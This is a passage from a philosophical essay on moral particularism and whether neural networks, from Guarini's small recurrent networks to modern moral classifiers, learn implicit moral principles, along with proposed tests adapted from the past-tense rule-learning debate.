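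Dancy's main argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If a thing looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Moral reasons seem to behave the same way. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to give it back, but perhaps not if you had stolen it from a library. Dancy concludes that no principle can fix in advance which way a feature will count.

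Generalists usually reply that a more detailed principle can account for the change. "Return what you borrow to anyone who had the right to lend it" gives the expected answer whether or not the lender stole the book. I think this reply succeeds against holism alone, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. Dancy must also claim that such refinements never end, or at least that they soon make the principle too long to use. Guarini calls a list "surveyable" if it is short enough to serve as a premise in someone's reasoning, and much of the later argument depends on this notion.

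Dancy also objects to the usual way of finding contributory principles, which is to imagine a feature on its own and ask which way it counts. Breaking a promise doesn't count against you if you could not have kept it, so a test that removes every other relevant feature also removes the information needed to tell whether the broken promise counts. Guarini proposes removing the other reasons for and against the action but keeping the conditions that determine whether a feature counts as a reason. He concedes that this works only if the same feature never serves as both a reason and a condition of this kind.

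Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked Dancy how anyone could learn to recognize new right actions from a limited number of examples if right actions have no pattern in common. Berko had raised the same question about the past tense with the made-up verb "rick". Dancy answered by pointing to neural networks, which might extend what they have learned to new cases without using any general moral rule.

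### Churchland's prototypes

The philosopher Paul Churchland, in *Rules*, argues more broadly that moral knowledge is a skill held in the brain's connections, not a list of rules. Chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule, yet an adult will scold a juvenile for stealing food from an infant and give the food back. Churchland's relative Aunt Betty lost all use of language after a stroke but remained trustworthy and still shared pastries fairly among the children. A congressman who went on television to defend the public display of the Ten Commandments could name only three of them. A basketball player who had memorized 10,000 rules could never find the relevant one in time to use it.

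Churchland thinks the brain uses prototypes instead. A prototype is a learned pattern for a typical kind of situation, and it includes expectations about what will happen next and what to do. To show how a network could sort things by prototype, he imagines one that classifies faces by emotion. A picture is encoded on 4,096 input units, which feed a layer of 80 units through 327,680 connections. That layer feeds five output units, one for each emotion. Training adjusts the connections so that different happy faces produce much the same pattern.

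In Churchland's moral example, a schoolchild sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. The child at once sees a theft, expects a quarrel, and tells Johnny off. If Michael had in fact stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, the child has applied the wrong prototype. Enough such evidence can make the brain switch to a better prototype, sometimes with a "click".

This is a plausible account of quick moral perception, but the arguments against rules apply only to explicit rules. A chimpanzee or Aunt Betty could still have implicit rules, as the adding machine does. Whether prototypes are compatible with principles depends on what places a new situation near "theft" rather than "borrowing". If taking something without permission always moves a situation closer to "theft", then a principle describes that part of the space. Checking this would require examining a real network,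 and Churchland's is only a sketch.

### Jack, Jill and the first network

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) examined a real but tiny neural network, a simple recurrent network that reads a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, the network copies the activity of its hidden units to a set of context units, which feed that activity back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. This memory lets the hidden units represent the whole case by the last phrase.

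Guarini trained the network on 22 cases, using verdicts from a poll of 60 students in an ethics class. In each case, Jack or Jill either killed the other or allowed the other to die. Most cases also included a motive, such as revenge or making money, or a consequence, such as saving many innocent lives, but none included both. Accounts differ on the number of new cases in the test. Wallach (2007) gives 38 in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, and a later account gives 62.

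The network did fairly well on new cases. It gave plausible verdicts on suicide, which did not occur in training, and on some cases that combined a motive with a consequence. It had trouble when a bad motive came with a good consequence. The students thought it unacceptable for Jill to kill Jack out of revenge even if this saved many innocent lives, but the network classified it as acceptable. After Guarini added six training cases with both a motive and a consequence, the network classified it as unacceptable. Wallach adds that the network could become biased towards one sex unless its training included matching cases for Jack and Jill.

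The network's verdicts conformed to two rules: killing always contributes to an action's wrongness, and a bad intention is enough to make an action wrong. But as Guarini noted, the network did not consult any moral rule the way a judge consults the law.

The rule about killing is a contributory principle, whereas the one about intentions is strict. But 28 training cases can't show that the network treated bad intentions as decisive. It may just have given them so much weight that nothing else in its vocabulary could outweigh them. Both descriptions fit every case Guarini could have given it. Telling them apart would take a case with a much greater benefit than that vocabulary could express.

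Guarini's other question was how to revise a verdict, a task for which he found networks "more problematic". People often test their verdicts with contrast cases, which are alike in all but one respect. Suppose someone accepts allowing a person to die in certain circumstances but rejects killing in the same circumstances. To decide whether to keep both verdicts, they have to ask whether the difference between killing and allowing to die can justify them. That question is about a kind of feature, which makes it close to a question about a principle. A network that outputs only a verdict cannot raise that question. Wallach likewise reports that the network could not give a rationale for its classifications, an ability Guarini considered essential for more developed moral machines. Guarini concluded that particularism may have some real insights but may underestimate the importance of certain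 principles.

### A map of 326 cases

Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) also questioned whether Dancy's view can explain why moral cases resemble one another to different degrees. Guarini's later work therefore looked at how a trained network arranges its cases.

The later network has eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. Each phrase has its own fixed pattern over the input units. The phrases cover the two people, "kills" and "allows to die", six motives and eight consequences. The output should be 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing, and some of them had several motives or consequences.

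Guarini at first set the target output to zero until the network had received the whole case. Networks learned much faster when they had to classify the case as it came in, and some could learn only this way.

The activity of the 24 hidden units after the last phrase gives 24 numbers, so each case is a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini used principal component analysis, a statistical method that rotates the space so that the first axis follows the direction along which the points vary most, the second follows the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. He then drew each case as a cone in three-dimensional space, using the cone's position, width, height, tilt and colours to show 14 of the dimensions at once.

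The first axis separated the verdicts completely, with the permissible cases to the left of zero and the impermissible ones to the right. The more features such as killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents a case had, the further right it generally lay. Self-defence, the relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved a case to the left. The network produced this arrangement as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being given any information about which cases were similar.

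Guarini was most interested in cases based on an argument by the philosopher Judith Thomson. In her example, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may walk away from the violinist, then abortion is permissible when a pregnancy results from rape, because both cases force one person to sustain another. Some people reply that walking away only allows someone to die, while abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to give the verdicts of people who hold this view. It learned to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as impermissible. There were four training cases and 33 test cases of each kind, and the network classified all of them as intended.

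In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) describes a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which frees her from nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. Guarini's network classified this as impermissible, but by his measure, the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones in the network's internal arrangement.

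That measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a group is scattered:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the case, μ is the average position of the group, and S is the covariance matrix, which measures how far the group spreads in each direction. In one dimension, this is the ordinary distance divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a case is 6 units from the centre of a group whose standard deviation is 3, and 4 units from the centre of a group whose standard deviation is 1. The distances are 2 and 4, so the case counts as closer to the first group, even though that group's centre is further away.

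Guarini suggested that this is how someone can reject abortion after rape, accept walking away from the violinist, and still feel the force of the comparison. In the network, the weights leading to the hidden units make the reasons in favour of the action outweigh the killing, while the weights leading to the output make the killing outweigh those reasons. However, the result depends on the measure of similarity and may partly reflect how widely the permissible cases are scattered. Guarini was not committed to this measure and knew of no evidence about which one fits people's judgments of moral similarity.

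### The argument against strong particularism

A holist could say that the network treats "killing to be free of a burden" as an indivisible whole rather than weighing killing against freedom from a burden. Guarini tested the parts separately. Given only "Jack kills Jill", which was not among its training cases, the network output "impermissible". When he kept the freedom from a burden but replaced "kills" with a pattern the network was not trained on, as a sort of blank, the output was "permissible". The arrangement of the cases was also evidence against the holist's reading, since each of the two features shifted cases in its own direction. If the combination were an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why it lay near other cases that shared only one of its parts.

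Guarini also argued against any holism on which features do not usually count for or against an action. If killing counted neither for nor against an action until the rest of the case was known, a learner could not apply what it learned from old cases to new ones. It would need a separate entry for each combination of features, as in a look-up table, and could not judge a new combination.

This argument overlooks systems that judge by analogy. The analogical model that Hofmann and colleagues compared with GPT-J stores old examples and classifies a new one by its overall resemblance to them. A moral version could classify two cases as similar because both involve killing, using a measure of resemblance but no principle about whether killing counts for or against an action. Such a system would probably still show tendencies, since most of its stored cases of killing would be labeled "impermissible",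 and a generalist could describe these tendencies as contributory principles. But these principles would only summarize the stored verdicts, and the system would not use them to produce new ones.

Dancy's own position is more moderate. He allows that a feature can count for or against an action by default, though other features may cancel or reverse this. Guarini replied with three cases in which a man stuck in the only exit of a cave traps other people inside. They can save themselves by killing him in the first case, gravely wounding him in the second, and asking him to make an effort to move in the third. Killing him seems morally more like wounding him than like asking him to move. If saving everyone's lives cancelled the moral weight of the killing, nothing would count against it, and it should resemble the request. So killing seems to count against an action even when the action is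 justified.

The cave case is a good example of a reason that still counts when it is outweighed, but it doesn't show that a reason can never count for an act in one case and against it in another. Guarini did not claim to have shown this. He held that contributory principles with some conditions attached can explain much of what Dancy wanted to explain without principles, and he thought intermediate positions were possible. In one of these, features would have strong tendencies that a mathematical description of the space could capture, but the conditions on them would be too long to state in words. Guarini had no evidence that his network fit this description.

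### Whether the principle does any work

These results describe the network well, but they are weaker evidence that it uses a contributory principle. A map of the hidden units shows where cases lie, but like decoding, it does not show what information the network uses to reach its verdicts. The test with the blank phrase changed the input, so it shows that the phrase "kills" affects the verdict but not how. A more direct test would be to find the direction in which killing moves cases within the space, remove it, and see whether the verdicts on killing all shift while other verdicts stay the same.

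The network would have a good chance of passing. "Kills" always enters as the same eight numbers and passes through the same weights, so there is an obvious candidate for the common cause that Davies required. The context units complicate this by letting the effect of a phrase depend on what came before. But a shift that varies in size and keeps the same direction would still fit what the weak version of a contributory principle predicts.

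Guarini called the network's contributory principles implicit in its weights, and added that another system might extract them and state them explicitly. His doctoral dissertation, *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998), was a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It denied that a lack of explicit rules is what sets networks apart from classical systems, and argued that networks cannot be understood as implementing what he called tacit rules. Budding later wrote that language models might well have tacit knowledge. The two claims conflict only if "tacit" means the same in both, and Guarini used his own definition. If both his dissertation and his later papers are right, an implicit contributory principle must be something less than a tacit rule.

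The encoding is a bigger problem. Lachter and Bever complained that Rumelhart and McClelland had chosen sound features that made the past tense easy to learn, but no input unit in that model stood for "regular verb". Guarini's network has an input pattern that stands for "kills", so it never has to infer a killing from a description of events. Its other phrases nearly all name what people already regard as moral reasons, such as revenge, self-defence and the saving of innocent lives. A network with these inputs was always likely to arrange its cases by those reasons. Training it to classify unfinished cases probably helped too, because that training rewarded changes to the verdict as each phrase arrived.

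The encoding also leaves out most of what a particularist would appeal to. Borrowing a book can stop being a reason to return it to the lender because of where the book came from, and a vocabulary of 18 phrases can express few such details. The network also couldn't learn that the same reason can count for an action in one case and against it in another unless its training verdicts included such a change, and nothing in Guarini's description suggests that they did. The experiment therefore means Dancy can't use an example he had hoped to use, but it is not evidence against holism about people's moral reasons.

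Guarini acknowledged that he had given the network the features it was supposed to use. He pointed out that "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no phrase in common, although both describe a violation of someone's autonomy. A person who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see the two as alike, whereas the network would need retraining. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, called for more work on processing cases automatically, so that nobody has to encode each variable by hand. Classifiers trained on ordinary text don't need hand-made phrases, but they have to learn to pick out the morally relevant features.

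Some philosophers think that noticing the morally relevant features of a situation is the hardest part of moral judgment. Graff (2024) argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that people can learn properly from moral examples because they share a form of life. He concludes that artificial agents are therefore unlikely to become fully competent, though they may manage in restricted areas of public morality. Guarini's network can't be evidence for or against this view, because Guarini picked out the relevant features himself before training began.

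## Which tests of rule learning carry over to moral judgment

The past-tense debate produced at least eight tests of whether a learner has a rule. Each has a moral counterpart, but moral principles differ from "add -ed" in ways that change what the results mean. A failure that would be strong evidence that a model of verbs lacks a rule may be weaker evidence when a moral classifier is tested, and sometimes it shouldn't be counted as a failure.

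### The idea of a moral grammar

In 1971, well before anyone trained a network on verbs, John Rawls suggested comparing moral knowledge with knowledge of a language. The philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail later developed the comparison most fully, and *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty* (Kürthy, 2019) defends a version of it. People can judge endlessly many new actions, so they can't be looking up stored verdicts. They must describe each action in more general terms and apply principles to the description.

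This applies Berko's reasoning about "ricked" to actions instead of verbs, and it has the same weakness. It shows that people have learned something general, but Rumelhart and McClelland's network had done that too. Kürthy's notion of a principle is also very broad. The cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard rejected moral principles and proposed that people judge every case by a single logic of fairness. Kürthy replied that this logic is itself a principle. By that standard, almost any classifier that does well on new cases has a principle.

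Hauser (2008) extended the comparison between language and morality to differences between cultures. On this view, biology limits the options and each culture selects from them, which yields "Korean or French" in language and "punishable or permissible killings" in morality. *Moral Nativism* (2017) found little evidence for such a model, though it acknowledged that people learn moral rules easily enough to suggest that the brain is somehow prepared for them. For a classifier, the likeness between linguistic and moral knowledge matters more than whether any of it is inborn, because the tests depend on that likeness.

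The critics Dupoux and Jacob pointed out in 2007 that language works in both directions. A listener gets from sounds to a thought, and a speaker gets from a thought to sounds, but nobody can work out the action from the verdict "wrong". A tester can therefore learn much less from a verdict than from a past tense. An incorrect past tense such as "membled" gives some evidence of how the network went astray, whereas a network choosing between two verdicts would be right half the time by guessing.

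Dupoux and Jacob also noted that moral judgment can draw on any kind of knowledge. To judge that fracking is wrong, someone has to know what it is and what it does to the environment. Kürthy answers that the moral part of the mind might receive only a summary worked out by other parts, such as the amount of harm. Either way, a classifier that labels fracking acceptable might have learned a sound principle about environmental harm but lack information about what fracking does.

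### How verdicts differ from past tenses

There is no agreed set of correct moral verdicts, and Hauser's comparison of moralities to languages makes moral disputes seem more harmless than they are. French speakers don't think Korean speakers are making a mistake, but two people who disagree about a killing usually each think the other is wrong.

People treat some moral claims as relative. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use the amount of agreement about a claim as evidence of whether it is universally true. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with the example of a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can conclude that July is in winter in one hemisphere and in summer in the other. In the same way, people may come to think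 that "don't marry your cousin" is true only by some standards and that "stealing is wrong" is true by all.

Testing only on cases where nearly everyone agrees would exclude many of the most informative ones, because rival principles differ mostly on disputed cases. Even unanimous verdicts might be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* entry notes that morality is meant to guide people as well as describe them, so people's bad judgments do not refute a moral theory.

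Exceptions also differ between the two domains. Speakers memorize "went", and knowing it helps with hardly any other verb. Moral exceptions usually have reasons that apply to other cases. Someone who understands why killing in self-defence can be permissible also knows something about defending a stranger, and about why the justification ends once the attacker has run away. A list of exceptions is a reasonable account of what English speakers know about irregular verbs, but a moral learner that had only a list would not understand the reasons for most of the exceptions on it.

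Baumard thought that exceptions count against principles altogether. If you own the only canoe at a river crossing, you may have a duty to take other people across, and you could make up a principle for that situation and another for the next. Kürthy replies that we should expect exceptions wherever several principles apply to the same case and further principles settle the conflict. The reply is fair, but it relies heavily on the principles that settle conflicts, so tests of a classifier should concentrate on exceptions.

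We also expect a moral principle to justify the verdict it causes. We don't expect this of "add -ed", since another ending would have worked just as well for "walked". The psychologist Jonathan Baron, in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), argued that moral rules should not be arbitrary in this way. A law that lets men vote but not women serves no reasonable purpose that applies only to men, so it is as arbitrary as a law that separates people by whether their birthdays are odd or even. A person could still learn such a law perfectly. Understanding a rule involves asking what it is for and changing it where it fails, as legislators do when they close a loophole. None of the tests from the past-tense debate measures this kind of understanding, so a classifier could pass them all with a principle that doesn't justify its verdicts.

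Finally, context matters more in morality. A grammatical rule that applied in some contexts but not others would be a poor candidate for a rule, but a moral principle about returning borrowed books can include a condition about stolen ones. If holism about reasons is right, we should expect such conditions, and sensitivity to context counts against a principle only if no manageable set of conditions describes that sensitivity.

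### Unfamiliar settings and the scope of new rules

Testing a network on an invented verb like "ploamph" corresponds to testing a moral classifier on a familiar kind of act in an unfamiliar setting, such as a lie told in Morse code or a promise broken on a submarine. If the classifier condemns ordinary lies but not the one in Morse code, it may have learned only the usual features of lies.

The test carries over with one large complication. Nobody thinks English reserves "-ed" for familiar-sounding verbs, but many rules of conduct apply only to some people or places; for example, only cashiers may take money from the till. A learner who sees a few violations has to work out how far the rule extends, and the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues have studied how people do this. In *Rational rules*, Nichols explains several features of moral rules by general-purpose statistical learning,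 without assuming an inborn moral grammar.

The main idea is the size principle. If a narrow rule and a broad one both fit the examples, the narrow one is more probable, and its lead grows with each example. May illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with six to ten sides and rolls it 12 times, getting less than 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls. But a six-sided die rolls less than 6 with probability 5/6 and a ten-sided die with probability 5/10, so the results are (5/3)¹², or about 460, times as probable with the six-sided die.

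In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people reason like this about rules. They told 480 adults about an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. In one condition, only one group lived there. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The researchers showed a video that singled out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule" for each. The adults then judged other ribbon-wearers, including a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. The researchers repeated the procedure with other clothing, such as hats, and varied the share of islanders who belonged to the group shown breaking the rule.

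| Share of islanders in the group with violations | Applied the rule to that group | Applied it to the other group | Applied it to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 83% | 71% | 72% |

People inferred a narrower rule when the violations came from a small minority, as the size principle predicts. Suppose the rule covers every ribbon-wearer and the video shows four violators chosen at random. The chance that all four come from a 20% minority is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 625 to 1. With an 80% majority, the chance is 0.8⁴, about 0.41, and the evidence favours the narrow rule by only about 2.4 to 1. People's answers shifted in the predicted direction, but by much less than these odds imply. Partington and colleagues also found that people inferred broad rules more often than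 an unbiased statistical learner would.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that the size principle, which also plays a part in learning what words mean, can explain how people come to draw moral distinctions such as the one between doing something and allowing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report an earlier finding that a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for people to infer a rule against causing the outcome but not against letting it happen.

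Ayars and Nichols found that they could shift that leap from one example by changing which other rules people had learned, so it may not come from an inborn bias alone. People who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that the next rule also forbade allowing. Three such rules had more effect than one. In another study, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

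A classifier that labels a lie told in Morse code as wrong has learned something that extends beyond familiar settings, although analogy with stored cases might be enough for that. If it doesn't label the lie as wrong, we can interpret the failure only if we know what it was trained on. Training examples that include only lies between friends give some support for treating lying as wrong only between friends. The failure counts against the classifier when its training covered many different settings and the unfamiliar feature of the new setting plainly doesn't matter.

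### Changes that shouldn't matter

On the rule account, a verb's meaning should not affect its regular ending. The moral version of this test is to change people's names, sex or nationality, or the wording of the case, and check whether the verdict stays the same. This test is easy to run and carries over well. Guarini's first network could fail it because the network sometimes became biased towards Jack or Jill.

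People also fail such tests. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* treats the influence of smells and other non-moral factors as a performance problem that does not reveal people's moral competence. That explanation is reasonable when something interferes from outside, but it rarely applies to a trained network. If the network rates a killing as worse when the description names "Jill" rather than "Jack", the bias comes from the same training as its response to killing. A network may still have both a principle and a bias. Passing the test shows very little unless the classifier also changes its verdict when it should, because a classifier that judges every act to be wrong would also pass.

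A tester also has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and people's reactions can't settle that. In the best-known moral thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody intervenes. About 85% of people approve of turning the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, when that is the only way to save the five. In other versions, the only way is to make a man fall from a footbridge into the trolley's path. Kürthy reports a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which 31% approved of using a pole to do this and 59% approved of using a switch.

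The man on the footbridge dies as a means of saving the others in both versions, and it is hard to see why muscle power should make such a difference. Many philosophers do think it matters whether a death is a means or a side effect, which might explain why even the switch on the footbridge gets less approval than the side track. A classifier that reproduces all three figures is a good model of people. But if the use of muscle power is morally irrelevant, the classifier has failed the substitution test, because its judgments change with muscle power just as people's do.

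Communities may also differ on which changes to a case are irrelevant. Partington and colleagues cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Anyone modelling Mbuti morality would therefore have to treat a change in the victim's group as relevant, though many of us think it shouldn't matter.

### Cases that differ in one relevant fact

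Rumelhart and McClelland's network could not distinguish "ring" from "wring" because it received only the sound. A similar test for moral judgment uses two cases that look almost the same but differ in one fact that matters. For example, a report that a tsunami killed a hundred people reads much like a report that a bomber did, but only the bomber did something wrong. This test is even more useful for morality than for verbs, because a moral exception usually has a reason, and we can use that reason to predict how the exception will combine with other facts.

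In an invented example, a classifier scores each fact about an action and adds up the scores. A positive total means the action deserves praise, a negative total means it is wrong, and zero means neither. Breaking a promise scores −3 and saving a life scores +4, so breaking a promise to save a life scores +1.

Suppose you promised to meet a friend for lunch, and the friend then released you from the promise. It is not wrong to stay at home. There are at least two ways to build a classifier that gets this right. An adding classifier gives release a score of +3 wherever it occurs. A cancelling classifier gives release no score of its own but uses it to switch off the −3 for breaking the promise. In symbols:

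adding: score = −3b + 4s + 3r

cancelling: score = −3b(1 − r) + 4s

Here b is 1 if the person broke the promise, s is 1 if they saved a life and r is 1 if the friend released them. Each is 0 otherwise.

| What the person did | Adding classifier | Cancelling classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise | −3 | −3 |
| Broke it to save a life | +1 | +1 |
| Released, and broke it | 0 | 0 |
| Released, and broke it to save a life | +4 | +4 |
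| Released, and kept it anyway | +3 | 0 |

The adding classifier gives a favorable verdict on going to the restaurant and eating alone. It has learned that being released from a duty is associated with better verdicts, which is true of the cases people usually describe, but it has not learned that release removes the duty.

An ordinary accuracy score can easily miss the difference. People seldom write about somebody who kept a promise after being released from it, because there is little to tell. If 5 of 1,000 test cases are like this, the adding classifier scores 99.5% and the cancelling one 100%. If there are none, both score 100%. Many classifiers have only two labels, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". With those labels, both would answer "not wrong" about the lunch, so adding that case to the test would not distinguish them.

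The two classifiers differ again if the person also does something slightly wrong. Suppose insulting a waiter scores −2, and someone who has been released from the promise goes to lunch anyway and insults the waiter. The cancelling classifier gives this a score of −2. The adding classifier gives it +1, and so classifies it as praiseworthy, because it counts the release in the person's favor and that outweighs the insult.

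Both classifiers have a contributory principle about breaking promises. The adding classifier satisfies the strong version, because it always gives the breach the same weight. But the cancelling classifier, which is more sensitive to context, has the better principle. A test that rewards treating a feature the same way every time, as the default test does for verbs, can therefore favour the wrong moral classifier.

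There is some evidence that contributory principles describe ordinary judgment. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher, held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, any of which can give way to a stronger one. *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy* (Schwind, 2017) compares claims implicit in Ross's theory with Mikhail's research and concludes that the results at least partly support Ross's approach.

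A single verdict also leaves out a distinction that people make. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found that people distinguish whether an action violates a moral rule from whether it is wrong, all things considered. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save a life has done the right thing but has still broken a promise. In the invented classifiers, the −3 reflects the broken promise, but the label "right" does not. A tester looking for contributory principles should therefore ask for both judgments, though a classifier trained only on final verdicts may be unable to give both.

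### Swapping who did what

The moral version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Mary can be a slightly stricter test, because swapping the roles should often change the verdict.

Suppose Ana attacked Ben, and Ben broke Ana's arm while escaping. Most people would excuse Ben. If Ben had instead attacked Ana and broken her arm, causing the same injury would plainly be wrong. If the names in the first story are swapped, so that Ben attacked Ana and Ana broke Ben's arm while escaping, Ana should be excused because she now has the role Ben had.

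This test carries over almost unchanged. A classifier that cannot keep track of who is the attacker and who is the victim cannot have a principle about self-defence, however good its overall score. Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because knowing who did what is not yet moral knowledge. Kürthy quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who points out that psychopaths can recognize that one person is intentionally hurting another. On Prinz's view, moral rules take such descriptions of actions as input, and the specifically moral part is the attitude that the action is wrong.

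### Applying a principle too widely

A learner would make the moral equivalent of a child's "comed" error if, after learning that lying is wrong, it began to condemn harmless white lies it used to accept. May notes that parents tell children not to lie but rarely explain the exceptions, so children have to infer the exceptions from their own experiences and those of others.

Young children sometimes extend a new rule too far. Partington and colleagues repeated the island experiment with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds took account of how large the group with the violations was. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everybody regardless, though their own descriptions of the rule showed some sensitivity to the evidence. This resembles overregularization only loosely, because nothing suggests that the younger children had once known the correct scope and lost it, and the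 evidence did not strictly determine a correct scope.

The test based on overregularization errors carries over worst. Even for verbs, it could not distinguish a rule from a network, and moral errors are harder to interpret. "Comed" contains the ending the child wrongly added, but the answer "wrong" doesn't show which principle was misapplied. For example, a classifier that condemns a killing in self-defence might have an ordinary principle about killing but lack the further principle that settles conflicts between principles.

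Applying a rule more widely than one's teachers did can also be an improvement. May counts the extension of voting rights to women and racial minorities as moral progress. A tester who scored the reformers' judgments against the prevailing views of their time would have counted many errors.

### Damage that spares some judgments

Patients such as FCL, who could produce irregular forms such as "took" but mostly failed on regular verbs, seemed to show that the two kinds of verb depend on separate mechanisms. Researchers can run a similar test on a moral classifier by damaging it and checking whether its verdicts on promises get worse while its verdicts on killing do not. This test works better on networks than on people because an experimenter can choose, repeat and undo the damage, while a neurologist can study only the patients available. Kürthy reports that critics of the comparison between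 morality and language do not think anyone has conclusively shown selective deficits in moral judgment, as researchers have in language.

The principle of double effect is a good example of what such a test could settle. Under this principle, an action with a bad effect can be permissible if the action aims at something good, the person foresees the bad effect but doesn't intend it, there is no other way to achieve the good, and the harm is not out of proportion to the good. People's judgments fit this principle fairly well, and Mikhail took it to be part of the moral grammar. Nichols suggested that two more ordinary sources might together produce the same judgments. A set of prohibitions, such as a rule against murder, would account for the first two conditions, and the ability to work out how to bring about the best outcome would account for the last two.

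On Nichols's account, damage to the prohibitions should make a learner more willing to approve of intended killings while it still objects to disproportionate harm. If a single mechanism handles the entire principle, damage should be less likely to impair one kind of judgment without the other. So far this is only a prediction, and the past-tense research gives reason for caution. Bird and colleagues found that an apparent loss of regular verbs could come from regular forms being harder to pronounce. Similarly, in a moral test, the cases about promises might be longer or more complicated than the cases about killing, so any damage would impair judgments about them more.

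### One cause inside the classifier

For a principle about promises, the common cause that Davies required would be a state inside the classifier that affects its verdicts on many kinds of promises, from lunch dates to loans. If experimenters change that state, those verdicts should shift together, and verdicts on cases that don't involve promises should stay roughly the same.

Unlike most of the other tests, this one does not require agreement on the right verdicts, because it measures whether a classifier has a principle, not whether the principle is good. A classifier could pass even if it had one internal state that made it approve of every broken promise.

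Holism complicates the test but doesn't invalidate it. If the score for breaking a promise changes from −3 to −5 in the two invented classifiers, both give −5 to an ordinary broken promise and −1 to a promise broken to save a life. When the friend has released the person from the promise, the cancelling classifier still gives 0 for breaking it, because the release switches off whatever score the broken promise has. The adding classifier gives −2, because its +3 for the release happened to balance the old −3 but doesn't balance −5. The exception is therefore tied to the principle only in the cancelling classifier.

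So to pass this test, a classifier's verdicts on promises must change where the principle applies and stay the same where a condition turns it off, but they need not all change by the same amount. Passing over a wide range of cases is the best evidence from any of the eight tests that the classifier has an implicit moral principle. Whether the principle justifies the verdicts is still an open question, because a rule about odd and even birthdays could also have a single internal cause.

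### What the features and labels supplied

Hand-picked features can solve even more of the problem for a moral classifier than they did for the past-tense network. Kürthy discusses a toy theory on which an action is permissible if it increases overall happiness. This principle is short and easy to apply, but converting a description of an event into an amount of happiness is where nearly all the difficulty lies. A network given that amount as input would have very little left to learn.

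The invented promise classifiers have the same defect, since their inputs already specify whether there was a promise and whether the friend released the person from it. A real classifier has to infer this from a remark like "don't worry about Thursday". Testing it on ordinary text not already sorted into moral features therefore matters more than testing a past-tense model on an improved sound code.

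Labels can also teach people a rule that has no moral basis. In an experiment described in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), 130 adults imagined choosing which of two groups of hostages kidnappers would release. A picture showed each group as a die with human figures inside the dots. Both groups always contained the same number of people. The computer marked the die with fewer dots as correct for some participants and the die with more dots as correct for others. After 30 rounds with this feedback, people kept applying the rule in 20 more rounds without it.

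The general rule those participants had learned for deciding who lives worked on new cases but made no moral sense. In a second experiment, participants preferred to save more people when the rule conflicted with doing so. They could weigh the labels against other moral knowledge, which a classifier that has learned about morality only from its labels may lack.

A principle learned from labels can still be the learner's own. As May observes, the evidence in Nichols's account is mostly what parents or society call a violation, so children depend on labels too. The source of a rule affects how much credit the learner deserves for finding it and how far we should trust it, more than whether the learner has it.

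Adults can nevertheless go beyond what they were taught. May's example is the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people, which took place in many age groups and religious denominations at once. When a relative or friend they loved came out as gay, many people noticed that they could not consistently respect that person's relationship and reject others like it. This reasoning is unlike counting violations, and no test from the past-tense debate measures it, because speakers never have to give up "went" when they notice that it is inconsistent with "walked".

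May suggests that artificial systems could provide evidence about Nichols's theory. If they do not learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that might count against the theory. The evidence would be fairly weak, because children already know a good deal about what people want and what promises are for when they start learning these rules. A network might fail because it lacks that knowledge, even if Nichols is right about how the learning works.

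## What experiments on modern moral classifiers show

Nearly all the phrases that Guarini chose for his networks named a moral reason. Since 2020, researchers have mostly trained language models on ordinary sentences, so the models have to learn which facts matter. The best-known of these classifiers matches people's verdicts on more than 90% of new cases. Such high scores can fall to about half when researchers edit the cases so that the verdict should change. Very few experiments have altered a classifier's internal workings to find out how it produces its verdicts.

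### Scores on new cases

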